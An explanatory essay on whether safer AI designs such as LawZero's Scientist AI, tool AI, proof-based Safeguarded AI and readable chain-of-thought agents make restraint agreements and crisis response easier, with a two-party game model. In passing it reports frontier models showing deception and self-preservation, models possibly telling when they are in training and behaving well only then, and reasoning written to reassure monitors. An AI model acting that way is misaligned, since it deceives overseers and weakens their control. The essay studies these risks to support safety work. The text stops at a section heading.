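# Safer AI designs prepared in advance: whether they make agreement and crisis response easier

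## The claim, and the objection it answers

A safer alternative is an AI design that would deliver much of the value of the prevailing design with less risk of catastrophe. Some people who work on catastrophic risk from AI want researchers to build one before any government is willing to require it. They expect it to make an agreement to restrain AI easier to reach, and to give companies and governments something they can adopt quickly after a serious incident.

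The leading companies increasingly design their AI systems as agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals with little human direction. A traveller who tells an agent to get her to Lisbon by Friday can expect it to compare flights, pick one and pay for it. Non-agentic AI predicts, explains or answers, and has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. For the same trip, it would estimate which flight is most likely to arrive on time. Much of the discussion of safer alternatives concerns non-agentic AI, but the difficulty is that the traveller would still have to book the flight herself.

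### Why a costly design looks useless

A safer design will probably cost more or do less. The performance, money or time a developer loses by using it is the safety cost, also called the alignment tax or safety tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, where "aligned" means roughly that the system does what people want. Similarly, a courier firm that fits speed limiters to its vans makes its deliveries later. If its rivals don't fit limiters, the firm loses customers and eventually removes its own.

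The usual remedy is coordination, in which companies or states limit what they do on the understanding that others will do the same. For example, the shops on a street may all close on Sundays even though none would dare to close alone. A safer design that puts developers at a disadvantage seems to matter only where coordination has already succeeded, because otherwise the developers who use it fall behind or abandon it. But developers who have coordinated have already done the hard part and could have simply agreed not to build the dangerous systems, so the safer design looks redundant.

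Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes the first half of this case in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He argues that nobody can use uncompetitive alignment techniques unilaterally. If developers don't know how to build a system that is both safe and competitive, they have to give up efficiency to keep control, and by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Regulation might prevent this within one country, though Christiano calls even domestic enforcement a huge headache. The problem is worse between countries, because a less prudent competitor could overtake a state that handicapped its own industry.

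Christiano says that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, but he wants to avoid it with very little sacrifice. He would count an alignment strategy as a success if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the share of resources going to alignment research and extra running costs shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful, even if the amount keeps growing. A design that permanently needs 50% more computing power than its rival fails this test, however safe it is.

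Christiano sets so strict a standard partly because people can easily tell when a method is plausibly competitive but find it very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will turn out to be. If a proposal forbids some development technique, anyone can see that it gives something up, but the size of the loss depends on how useful the technique would have become. Anyone who prepares a less competitive alternative in advance has to estimate this kind of loss.

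A broader worry is also that the world will eventually need global coordination over dangerous technology, whatever happens in AI research. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, accepted that solving AI control only delays the inevitable in this respect, but he still thought the work looked high-impact.

### The reply, as two arguments

The objection depends on treating the chance of coordination as fixed, whatever the parties would have to give up. Write p for the chance that companies or states agree on restraint when no safer alternative exists, and q for the chance when one does. The objection needs p and q to be equal, or nearly so. (It also needs people to care little about having the benefits of AI once an agreement is in place, which is hard to believe.)

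Christiano himself gives a reason to think that q is larger. He writes that society will be able and willing to pay some efficiency cost for reliably aligned AI, but that a higher cost makes coordination harder. He wants the research community to make the coordination problem as easy as possible. The forum entry on the alignment tax credits him with distinguishing ways to pay the tax, such as helping groups coordinate, from ways to reduce it. If he is right that higher costs make coordination harder, reducing the tax also makes it easier to get people to pay what remains.

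The case for preparing an alternative combines two arguments. The agreement argument is about cost:

1. Companies and states resist restraint partly because of what they would have to give up.
2. A working alternative reduces that loss.
3. So an agreement on restraint becomes more likely.

The crisis argument is about timing:

1. Serious incidents open short periods in which change becomes possible.
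2. In such a period, companies and governments can adopt only what someone has already prepared.
3. So preparation before the incident decides what they adopt.

To illustrate the agreement argument, suppose a company expects the riskier design to be worth 100 to it. If a treaty forbids that design and the company has no alternative, it loses 100. If it can use a safer design worth 70 instead, it loses only 30. This makes the treaty much easier to sign, but the company still has a reason to cheat, and a stronger one if cheating would also let it take customers from rivals that comply.

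In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, supports the first premise and, more guardedly, the second. He points out that even perfectly executed restraint delays whatever unique benefits the restrained systems would have brought. He thinks restraint is less likely to be adopted if it comes without serious plans for benign applications and for approving new systems. He also thinks there may be many ways to build narrower or less agentic systems, which could in principle provide many of the same benefits. But he is less hopeful than Anthony Aguirre, who proposed in 2025 to give up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability and to develop "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than advocates of such strategies tend to hope, which would mean that the 70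 in the invented numbers is too high.

The word "partly" matters in the first premise because Carlsmith also lists obstacles to restraint that have little to do with forgone benefits: signatories may violate an agreement in secret, some states may never join, and some actors do not think the risk is real. An alternative that required giving up less might reduce the sceptics' opposition a little, since people mind a small sacrifice less than a large one even when they think it pointless, but it would not help show whether a rival is cheating. The conclusion also holds only if other things stay equal, in particular if the prospect of a safer design does not weaken the will to restrain the riskier one.

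The crisis argument depends on warning shots, which are incidents short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger credible, as when a small kitchen fire prompts a household to buy smoke alarms. Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. He thinks this might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and he supports efforts to use such shifts when they come. However, he wants to prepare the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", and this is different from preparing a replacement for the riskier design.

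That difference exposes a weakness in the second premise of the crisis argument. A government can order a halt without any new technology, and a company can go back to an older model. The premise is far more plausible for replacements, which nobody can design and test in a few weeks. The conclusion is also a little too strong. Preparation determines which options are available when the incident comes, but if there are several, something else has to determine which one is chosen.

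The two arguments also require the design to be developed to different degrees. Negotiators with years to work might be able to use a convincing prototype and a credible estimate of its cost. A prototype would be of little help in the weeks after an incident, when the alternative would have to be already built, tested and scalable enough for companies to adopt in the time a decision allows.

Much of this thinking draws on a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every state has since ratified it, and related compounds replaced CFCs in many uses. If those substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, the case supports the argument that preparing safer AI designs in advance makes agreement easier. But if the treaty led industry to develop the substitutes, the case supports requiring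 a safer design first and expecting industry to supply it.

### Bengio's reasons for building one

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the Turing Award for helping develop modern machine learning, is trying to build a safer alternative. He launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he said he did so because of evidence that frontier models were developing dangerous capabilities and behaviours, including deception and self-preservation, while competition was pushing companies and countries to accelerate without enough caution. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he attributed the problem to goals that AI systems have but that nobody chose to give them.

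Bengio's answer is a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which LawZero would train to understand, explain and predict. He compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He suggests it could generate hypotheses for scientific research and might one day serve as a foundation for safe agents. It could also act as a guardrail on somebody else's agent, estimating whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm and blocking it if so. Because a guardrail leaves the agent in place, only some of what LawZero plans is strictly an alternative to agents.

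TRT World reported that LawZero began with $30 million and over a dozen researchers. Bengio's stated aim at that point was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI laboratories would provide the resources to train it at the scale of current frontier systems. He wants that scale because he thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The reasoning behind both arguments is similar, in that a demonstration comes first and large institutions commit afterwards. But Bengio hoped to get money from these institutions, and an agreement to restrain agents is a further step.

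Some of the money has come from Canada and Germany. LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the two countries in September 2026, and linked the need for alternatives to recent incidents in which AI systems had crossed safety boundaries. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister for digitalization, described the design as an alternative to potentially uncontrollable autonomous agents. The funding is reasonable evidence that a research programme can attract public money before it has a finished product, but it is weak evidence for the agreement argument. The three ministers quoted in the announcement spoke of sovereign capacity, national values, jobs and safe technology, and none of them mentioned a limit on what other developers may build.

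In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to employees of the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that he did not believe the world was on track for sufficient regulation in time. He recalled the Baruch plan of 1946, an American offer to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would step out of the race first. With this in mind, he presented safe-by-design AI as the path forward and said that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more in funding.

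This makes his position vulnerable to the objection. If regulation does not arrive in time, LawZero's design will have to compete with agents whose developers accept more risk, and Christiano expects a design to lose under those conditions if safety makes it much less competitive. For LawZero's design to succeed, either safety must reduce its competitiveness very little, or its existence must change what governments are willing to do.

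### Two stronger claims

A stronger claim is that a safe design would win in the market unaided. This would be true in the extreme case that the writers markovial and Dakara call "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance and so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other extreme, "Max Tax", aligning the system loses all of its performance. They expect reality to fall in between. Bengio sometimes leans towards the optimistic end. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes him as saying that recent events show safety to be "itself a core capability". But his account of the market points the other way. He said companies pour resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Fortune), and he called the pressure to automate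 work "irresistible".

For the agreement argument to hold, a safe design only has to make restraint noticeably less painful than going without the technology altogether. It doesn't have to outcompete unsafe designs by itself, and if it did, developers would use it without an agreement. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible target. Christiano aims for safe designs whose disadvantage relative to unsafe ones shrinks towards zero, partly because he distrusts estimates of any larger disadvantage. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets a less demanding target. His definition of a solution does not require developers to keep pace with extremely incautious rivals. He also wants to keep open the options of getting the benefits of superintelligent AI without building superintelligent agents and of giving up some benefits for the sake of safety.

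Bengio rejects the other strong claim, that a safe design would be enough without rules. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed using non-agentic systems to monitor agents and also emphasised the need for regulation. He told Fortune, according to Goldman, that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, which is one reason he gave LawZero a board to decide whom it collaborates with and how it shares its work. Building a safer system also does not remove the riskier one from the market. Spreadsheets, Christiano's example, have been available for decades, but companies still build agents because agents can do things that spreadsheets cannot. Unless a safer design closely matches the riskier one, some developers will have a reason to choose the riskier one until a rule or an agreement stops them.

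## What makes a safer design ready, and which AI designs come close

A government that forbids a riskier AI design needs to know what people can use instead and how soon they can have it. A safer alternative is ready when its developers have built and tested it and can supply it at scale in the time available, which might be ten years for a treaty but three weeks after an accident.

Imagine a hospital group that uses AI agents to buy its medicines. Every night the agents read the stock figures, predict what the wards will need, choose suppliers and pay them. A regulator who wants the hospitals to use something safer could put any proposed design through six tests:

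1. Coverage: which of the agents' jobs does the new design do? A system that only predicts demand leaves the buying to the staff.
2. Safety cost: how much performance, money or time do the hospitals lose on the jobs it does do?
3. Evidence of safety: what grounds does anyone have for thinking it less dangerous than the agents?
4. Frontier scale: does it still work, and stay safe, when developers make it as capable as the most advanced systems?
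5. Switching time: how long would the hospitals need to install it and connect it to their suppliers?
6. Outside confirmation: can an inspector or a rival tell that the hospitals are really using it?

The agreement argument depends heavily on coverage and safety cost, which determine how much a party gives up by signing. It also depends on outside confirmation, because a party that can't tell whether its rivals have switched has less reason to switch itself. The crisis argument depends most on switching time. A design can do well on one test only because it does badly on another. A pocket calculator has almost no safety cost for adding up invoices, but it covers too few of an agent's uses for anyone to accept it as a replacement.

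### What falls short of a ready alternative

The hospitals can't install a research idea, even one with a convincing mechanism and a proof. They might install a guardrail quite soon. They would keep their agents and add a second system that blocks suspicious orders, so they would lose little coverage. But harmful orders that the guardrail mistook for harmless ones would still get through.

A fallback model, an older or less capable model that a developer can return to, does well on switching time because it has already run at scale. But it is usually a weaker version of the same design, so any safety it offers comes from being less capable, and fallbacks will become more capable as today's frontier models become fallbacks themselves. A pause has no coverage because it removes the agents without replacing them, so the staff go back to ordering by phone. It may still be the right response to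 an emergency.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a non-agentic system whose researchers have published both a mechanism and a mathematical case for its safety. An early account, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), describes a world model that proposes theories to explain the available data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

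If a batch of vaccine in the hospital's store turned cloudy, the world model might generate explanations such as a failed fridge or a mistake at the factory. The inference machine would estimate how likely each explanation is and whether the rest of the stock is safe to use. Both parts track their uncertainty, so the system doesn't present a guess as a certainty.

LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). LawZero wants to limit goal-directedness and affordances while letting intelligence grow.

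Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specified the design more exactly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is computed by giving every theory a starting probability, higher for simpler theories, and then shifting probability towards the theories that explain the data well. Nobody can do this exactly for every theory that words, mathematics or code can express, so the Predictor only approximates the posterior.

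Another component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can estimate the probability of each suggested fact and average over the possibilities. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that the fridge failed, a 90% chance that the vaccine is spoiled if the fridge failed, and a 5% chance that it is spoiled if the fridge didn't fail. The averaged answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the Predictor's direct answer is 40%, at least one of its estimates is wrong, and the training objective penalises such inconsistencies. People can also inspect the Explainer's suggestions.

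#### Separating claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns by predicting human text, which is full of people flattering, lying and trying to save themselves. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model that learns to imitate such text also picks up the drives behind it. LawZero proposes changing the data before training, through a process called epistemic contextualization. This would turn most documents into records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, "The fridge is working" would become "the night porter wrote on 3 May that the fridge was working". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

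The record of the porter's claim is true even if he was lying. The Predictor still has to estimate whether the fridge was working, because the Explainer must always include the claim being true among the possible explanations for why someone made it. The temperature log, the cloudy vials and the porter's habit of skipping his rounds all affect that estimate. A user who later asks whether the fridge was working should get the probability that it was, whereas a system trained to imitate people might give her what a porter would typically write.

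Bengio and colleagues expect facts to play a large part in the Predictor's explanations because a single fact can account for many reports from different people. But thousands of reports can also agree because everyone copied the same mistake, and for most claims the data never contain the right answer. The researchers therefore treat their expectation as an assumption to test with experiments. For example, they suggest paraphrasing and translating a question to see whether the answers agree.

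#### Training without rewards for consequences

LawZero's second safeguard is that training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, which *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls consequence invariance. For example, if a system publishes a forecast that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the forecast. A developer who rewarded the system whenever its published forecasts came true would partly be rewarding it for causing bank failures.

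The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of data. Developers could train it to predict what would happen if it published a forecast. They could add the actual outcome to the data for a later training run, but they could not use it to adjust the current system or choose between versions of it. This restriction rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about particular states of the world. It also rules out rewarding answers because users approve of them, a standard part of how companies train models today.

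The formal definition of consequence invariance uses relabelling. For example, heads and tails can be swapped throughout for a future coin toss, leaving the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant training process treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart in the same way, so it can't favour predictors whose answers tend to produce heads. The protection grows with the number of such symmetries in the world, but Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many there are in realistic cases.

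The Predictor never acts on its own. Separate code, which people can audit, decides whether to release an answer based on the Predictor's estimates of harm. For example, the Predictor might estimate that a specified harm has a 1% probability if the system stays silent and a 2% probability if it answers. Answering would then raise the natural logarithm of the odds by 0.7, from about −4.6 to −3.9, and the code would withhold the answer if its threshold were an increase of 0.5. LawZero would use the same kind of estimate to check actions proposed by someone else's agent.

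### What the safety case proves

Even if a perfectly trained Predictor would be safe, training might stop at an imperfect one that happens to mislead people in a harmful way. The main theorem of the July 2026 paper puts a limit on the chance of this.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, over its whole deployment behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be a cap on the factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

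probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. No band starts with a dangerous share above R, and training multiplies that share by at most C, so the average over all the bands can't exceed C × R. The paper describes the theorem as algebraic once one grants that C exists. How much reassurance it offers depends on whether R and C are both small, which the paper argues for but doesn't establish for any specific scenario.

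They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot causes a harm only if it approves 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

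The paper describes this figure as only illustrative and states that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, the example is persuasive largely because it treats errors as independent. If a guardrail underestimates the danger whenever a user jokes about dying, that one flaw could produce thousands of errors in the same direction. The appendix allows for a similar problem, since its estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely without changing their loss.

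R would also be hard to measure. If researchers drew networks with random settings and counted the dangerous ones, they would almost never see one accurate enough for a developer to deploy. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among trained ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

The safety case has other conditions. The Bayesian posterior must be safe behind the guardrail, and it may not be, because many individually acceptable answers might add up to something harmful. Designers also have to specify the harm. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner with the same data would expect, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, malicious queries and agents built on top of the Predictor.

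They also give a simpler result that doesn't need C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the Predictor will be too. Bengio and colleagues used a similar idea in the 2025 paper to claim that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power, and they contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more. But the simpler result holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and regulators have to decide about systems trained with a finite amount.

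### What experiments have tested

The July paper contains no experiment on a trained Scientist AI and leaves empirical validation to future work. It also specifies what contextualization has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it, so a developer who wanted to use the method today would have to invent one of its main parts.

LawZero lists among its research a related experiment on ordinary language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique that developers use only in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is in training. This is a reason to worry that current models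 might behave well only during training, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would be better.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) is closer to the design. It tests whether frontier language models already have the consistency that LawZero wants to train into the Predictor, meaning that a direct answer matches the average over possible explanations, as in the vaccine example. Earlier work it cites found that language models violate even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. LawZero's training would have less to add on this point if current models turned out to be consistent, and if not, LawZero would still have to show that its training fixes the problem.

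### Criticisms and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn what causes what without taking actions. Hospital records might show that patients who receive a certain drug die more often than those who don't. The drug might be killing them, or doctors might be giving it to the sickest patients. More records of the same kind won't show which is true, but a trial that assigns the drug at random could. LawZero forbids the Predictor to experiment on the world during training, so the essay concludes that the Predictor will never be a good scientist.

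One commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The response was that such a system would only index what humans already know. A better reply is that, under LawZero's own design, the data would include medical studies and replicated measurements, so the Predictor could learn from interventions that other people carried out. The 2025 paper also proposes using the system to design new experiments, which humans could run.

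This reply addresses the claim that causal learning is impossible, but not the essay's more practical complaint that seeking out information like an agent is usually the best way to do science. On this view, LawZero will always trail laboratories that let their systems explore. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could in principle recover everything an ordinary language model learns from text, with the same architecture, data and computing power. They haven't verified this, and they compare the Predictor with a model that predicts text, while the commercially important rivals are agents, which developers also train by trial and error.

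LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if it's right, the hospitals could still give up a lot by using the safer design, because they need medicines ordered as well as accurate forecasts of which ones will run out.

The essay also expresses doubt that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The July paper partly avoids this problem by using statements in ordinary language, but this assumes that the Predictor understands them as people intend. The essay also raises the concern that a system trained on human data might learn to play a malicious character. Contextualization is meant to solve this problem, but LawZero does not yet have a working method for it.

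Bengio and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that the Predictor might hold information internally that never appears in its answers, a problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. They reply that the Explainer has to state the facts it relies on, and that training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. They accept that this is only a partial solution, because it misses anything the system doesn't express in words.

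### Money, computing power and time

LawZero now has much more money to test these claims. When it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, it had raised a little over 35 million US dollars in total. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, several times that amount. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is providing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, which is worth slightly more.

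The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero will set up the infrastructure with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. The chipmaker NVIDIA had already donated computing resources in July 2026, and LawZero said it would use them to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail. A guardrail is a sensible first product because customers could add it to agents they already use. But its success would give negotiators little evidence about whether companies could do without those agents.

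Switching to Scientist AI itself would probably take much longer. LawZero doesn't intend to start from an existing language model, so a company couldn't convert the one it has. It would have to contextualize its data, train a new system, and find people or other software to do the work its agents used to do.

Outsiders would also find it difficult to confirm consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour alone. So an inspector would need to see the training code and data, and to know how the developer chose between versions. A company that kept whichever version made the most money would violate consequence invariance even if it never changed the training code.

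### Narrow tools, proofs and readable reasoning

Aguirre's proposal for tool AI, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), starts from systems that people already know how to build. It allows powerful tools as long as they lack high autonomy, generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how valuable a narrow tool can be. Hospitals could similarly use software to forecast demand for medicines and leave the purchasing to staff.

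Narrow tools are therefore the most ready of the alternatives for narrow jobs. Developers who choose them for safety may give up nothing in a field where a specialised tool already beats a general system, and a great deal where a company wants one system to handle whatever comes up. A narrow tool is less likely to escape human control, but one that designs molecules could still help someone design a poison. Aguirre would also cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can examine a system's goals, but they can't tell from the count whether a large system is a tool or an agent.

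The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, aims to use mathematical proof to make AI safe. Under its original plan, experts would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must never happen. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid and a proof that this meets the specification, and a simpler program would check the proof. ARIA has since shifted the programme's emphasis from training specialised AI towards the mathematical tools.

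Outside confirmation could be this approach's great strength, because anyone with the model and the specification can check the proof, whoever produced it. However, the proof covers only what is in the model. If the engineers forget that power lines sag in hot weather, a system with a flawless proof may still allow a blackout. They also have to build a model for each new use, which limits coverage and lengthens the switching time. It is hard to see how they would build one for an assistant that answers any email a hospital receives.

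A more modest proposal keeps the agents but requires that people can read their reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading these steps gives developers a chance to catch bad intentions early, but that developers could easily lose this chance. Further training might make the steps harder to read, and new architectures might let models reason without words.

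Some later evidence is encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. They also found that a developer could sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, performs as well and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. They measured how much more computing power this safer option needs, and the other candidates mostly lack such a measurement.

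An agent that reasons in readable text can do nearly everything other agents do, and developers could adopt this design quickly where their models already reason in words. But the system is still an agent, so the proposal is more a safeguard for agents than a replacement for them. An outsider checking the system would need to see both its reasoning and its training history, because a developer can train a model to write reassuring steps.

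In the table below, "missing" means that the works discussed here include no measurement for that test. The other entries are judgements based on those works.

| Design | Coverage | Safety cost | Evidence of safety | Frontier scale | Switching time | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Forecasts, explanations and guardrails; no independent action | Missing | Theorem with unproven conditions; tests on a trained system missing | Missing | Probably long; first products planned for 2027 | Needs access to training code, data and version choices; trial missing |
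| Narrow or tool AI | Good for defined jobs, poor for open-ended ones | Small in some fields, large for general work | Limited scope is a good reason; general measurement missing | Avoids the most capable general agents by design | Short where a product exists | Inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell tools from agents |
| Safeguarded AI | Jobs that experts can model mathematically | Missing | Proof, if the model and specification are right | Missing | Long for each new use; measurement missing | Potentially strong, since others can check the proof |
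| Agents with human-readable reasoning | Nearly all uses of current agents | Extra computing power, measured in some cases | Experiments on existing models; may not last | Works on some advanced models; future systems uncertain | Short where models already reason in words | Needs access to reasoning and training history; trial missing |

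## How the cost of a safer design changes the incentive to agree

Companies or states that sign an agreement to restrain AI must prefer a world where everyone keeps it to one where nobody does. Each must also have a reason to keep it when it could gain by cheating. Lowering the cost of a safer design helps with both, but how much this prevents cheating depends on why a party would want to cheat.

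### A model with two parties

A small model can separate the reasons. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Two ferry companies that serve the same island could each run fast boats or slower ones. Fast boats occasionally spill fuel, which closes the harbour to both companies. Slower boats never spill but cost more to run. If only one company uses fast boats, it also takes passengers from the other.

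Two companies or states choosing between AI designs could face a similar problem. Each picks the safe design or the risky one, and the outcome depends on three quantities:

- c is the safety cost, which each user of the safe design pays.
- h is the expected harm (the chance of an accident times the damage) that each user of the risky design imposes on both parties, including itself.
- a is the competitive advantage from defecting. A party that uses the risky design alone gains a, and its rival loses the same amount.

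The table shows what one party gets in each case. Zero stands for using the risky design with no harm and no advantage.

| | Rival uses the safe design | Rival uses the risky design |
|---|---|---|
| Party uses the safe design | −c | −c − a − h |
| Party uses the risky design | a − h | −2h |

Suppose the rival uses the safe design. The party gets −c if it does the same and a − h if it doesn't, so it has no reason to choose the risky design if h ≥ a + c. If the rival uses the risky design, the party compares −c − a − h with −2h, which leads to the same condition. When h is at least a + c, both parties can therefore be expected to use the safe design without an agreement.

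If both choose the safe design, each gets −c. If both choose the risky one, each gets −2h, because each is harmed by its own design and its rival's. An agreement to use the safe design is therefore worth having only if c is below 2h.

Between these limits the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off restrained but each gains by cheating. A cheat saves the safety cost and wins the advantage, but suffers the harm from its own design, so its net gain is a + c − h. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch it and p the penalty it then pays. Restraint holds if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

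q × p ≥ a + c − h

For example, let h = 5 and a = 4:

| Safety cost c | Each party's result if both are safe | Each party's result if both are risky | Result for a lone cheat | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −12 | −10 | −1 | Agreement not worth having |
| 6 | −6 | −10 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −10 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −10 | −1 | None |

A cost of 12 might represent giving up AI agents with nothing to replace them. The parties would rather take the risk, because they would be losing 12 to avoid losing 10. If a safer design lowers the cost to 6, an agreement is worth 4 to each party, but a party that cheats loses only 1 instead of 6. Deterring cheating then requires about a 50% chance of a penalty of 10. At a cost of 2, a 10% chance of the same penalty is enough. Once the cost falls to 1, nobody gains by cheating.

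A cheaper design can therefore make up for weaker inspection, which is useful because AI agreements are hard to verify. But it can't always replace inspection. Suppose the safe design is free and the advantage is 10. A state that cheats gains 10 and suffers an expected harm of 5, so deterring it still takes an expected penalty of 5, the same as when the design cost 6 and the advantage was 4. This might happen if a state wanted military agents to overpower its neighbour, even though non-agentic AI met all its civilian needs at no extra cost.

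Whether the parties want an agreement also depends on how much harm they expect. If they think h is only 1, they will want one only if the safety cost is below 2. A design that costs 0.5 would interest them, but with a = 4 it would still take an expected penalty of 3.5 to deter them from cheating. A low-cost design can therefore persuade sceptics to negotiate, but they will be more tempted to cheat than parties who fear an accident.

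### When a better design also reduces the advantage

So far, the advantage of using a risky system has stayed the same while the safety cost changed. In reality, both may fall together. If a safer system forecasts demand almost as well as a risky one, a company that secretly uses the risky one won't win many more customers.

Suppose the advantage is always two-thirds of the safety cost. At a cost of 6, the advantage is 4, and the parties need an expected penalty of 5, as before. At a cost of 3, the advantage is 2, and the parties no longer need a penalty, because a + c = 5 = h. If the advantage had stayed at 4, they would still have needed a penalty of 2. Improving the safer design reduces the required penalty more here because each reduction in its cost also reduces the advantage from cheating.

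This should happen where customers care little about small differences, but it is much less likely where whoever is slightly ahead gets everything. If two trading firms compete to buy the same underpriced share, the one that is a thousandth of a second faster gets all of it, so halving its lead wouldn't change the result. The less safe design also keeps its advantage if the safer one does some jobs very well and others not at all. For example, a perfect forecasting system doesn't reduce what a rival gains from agents that can negotiate and make purchases.

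A safer design meets Christiano's target of being competitive only if it is cheap to run and doesn't lose to its rivals. Anyone who measures only its running costs will therefore overestimate how much it helps.

### Why the objection fails in the middle range

The objection to preparing a costly safer design was that it is useless without coordination and redundant with it. In the model, this is right when the design's cost is very high or very low. With h = 5 and a = 4, reducing the cost from 14 to 12 achieves nothing, because the parties still prefer the risk. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 saves them money, but they would have used the safe design anyway.

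In intermediate cases, whether coordination succeeds depends on the cost of the safe design. Suppose negotiators can arrange an expected penalty of 3. Restraint then holds if the safe design costs 4 or less, but fails if it costs 5 or 6. An engineer who lowers the cost from 6 to 4 therefore makes the agreement possible.

Nobody will know in advance how large a penalty the negotiators can arrange. If every expected penalty from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the chance of restraint is zero at a cost of 12, 50% at a cost of 6 and 90% at a cost of 2. The objection depends on the chance of coordination being about the same with or without an alternative, and in this example it clearly isn't.

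But the objection is much stronger with an advantage of 10. A design that costs 6 would then need an expected penalty of 11, which is unattainable, and even a design that costs nothing would have only a 50% chance. So the agreement argument depends heavily on how much of the motive to use risky AI comes from its usefulness rather than from the wish to beat a rival.

### What else makes cooperation more likely

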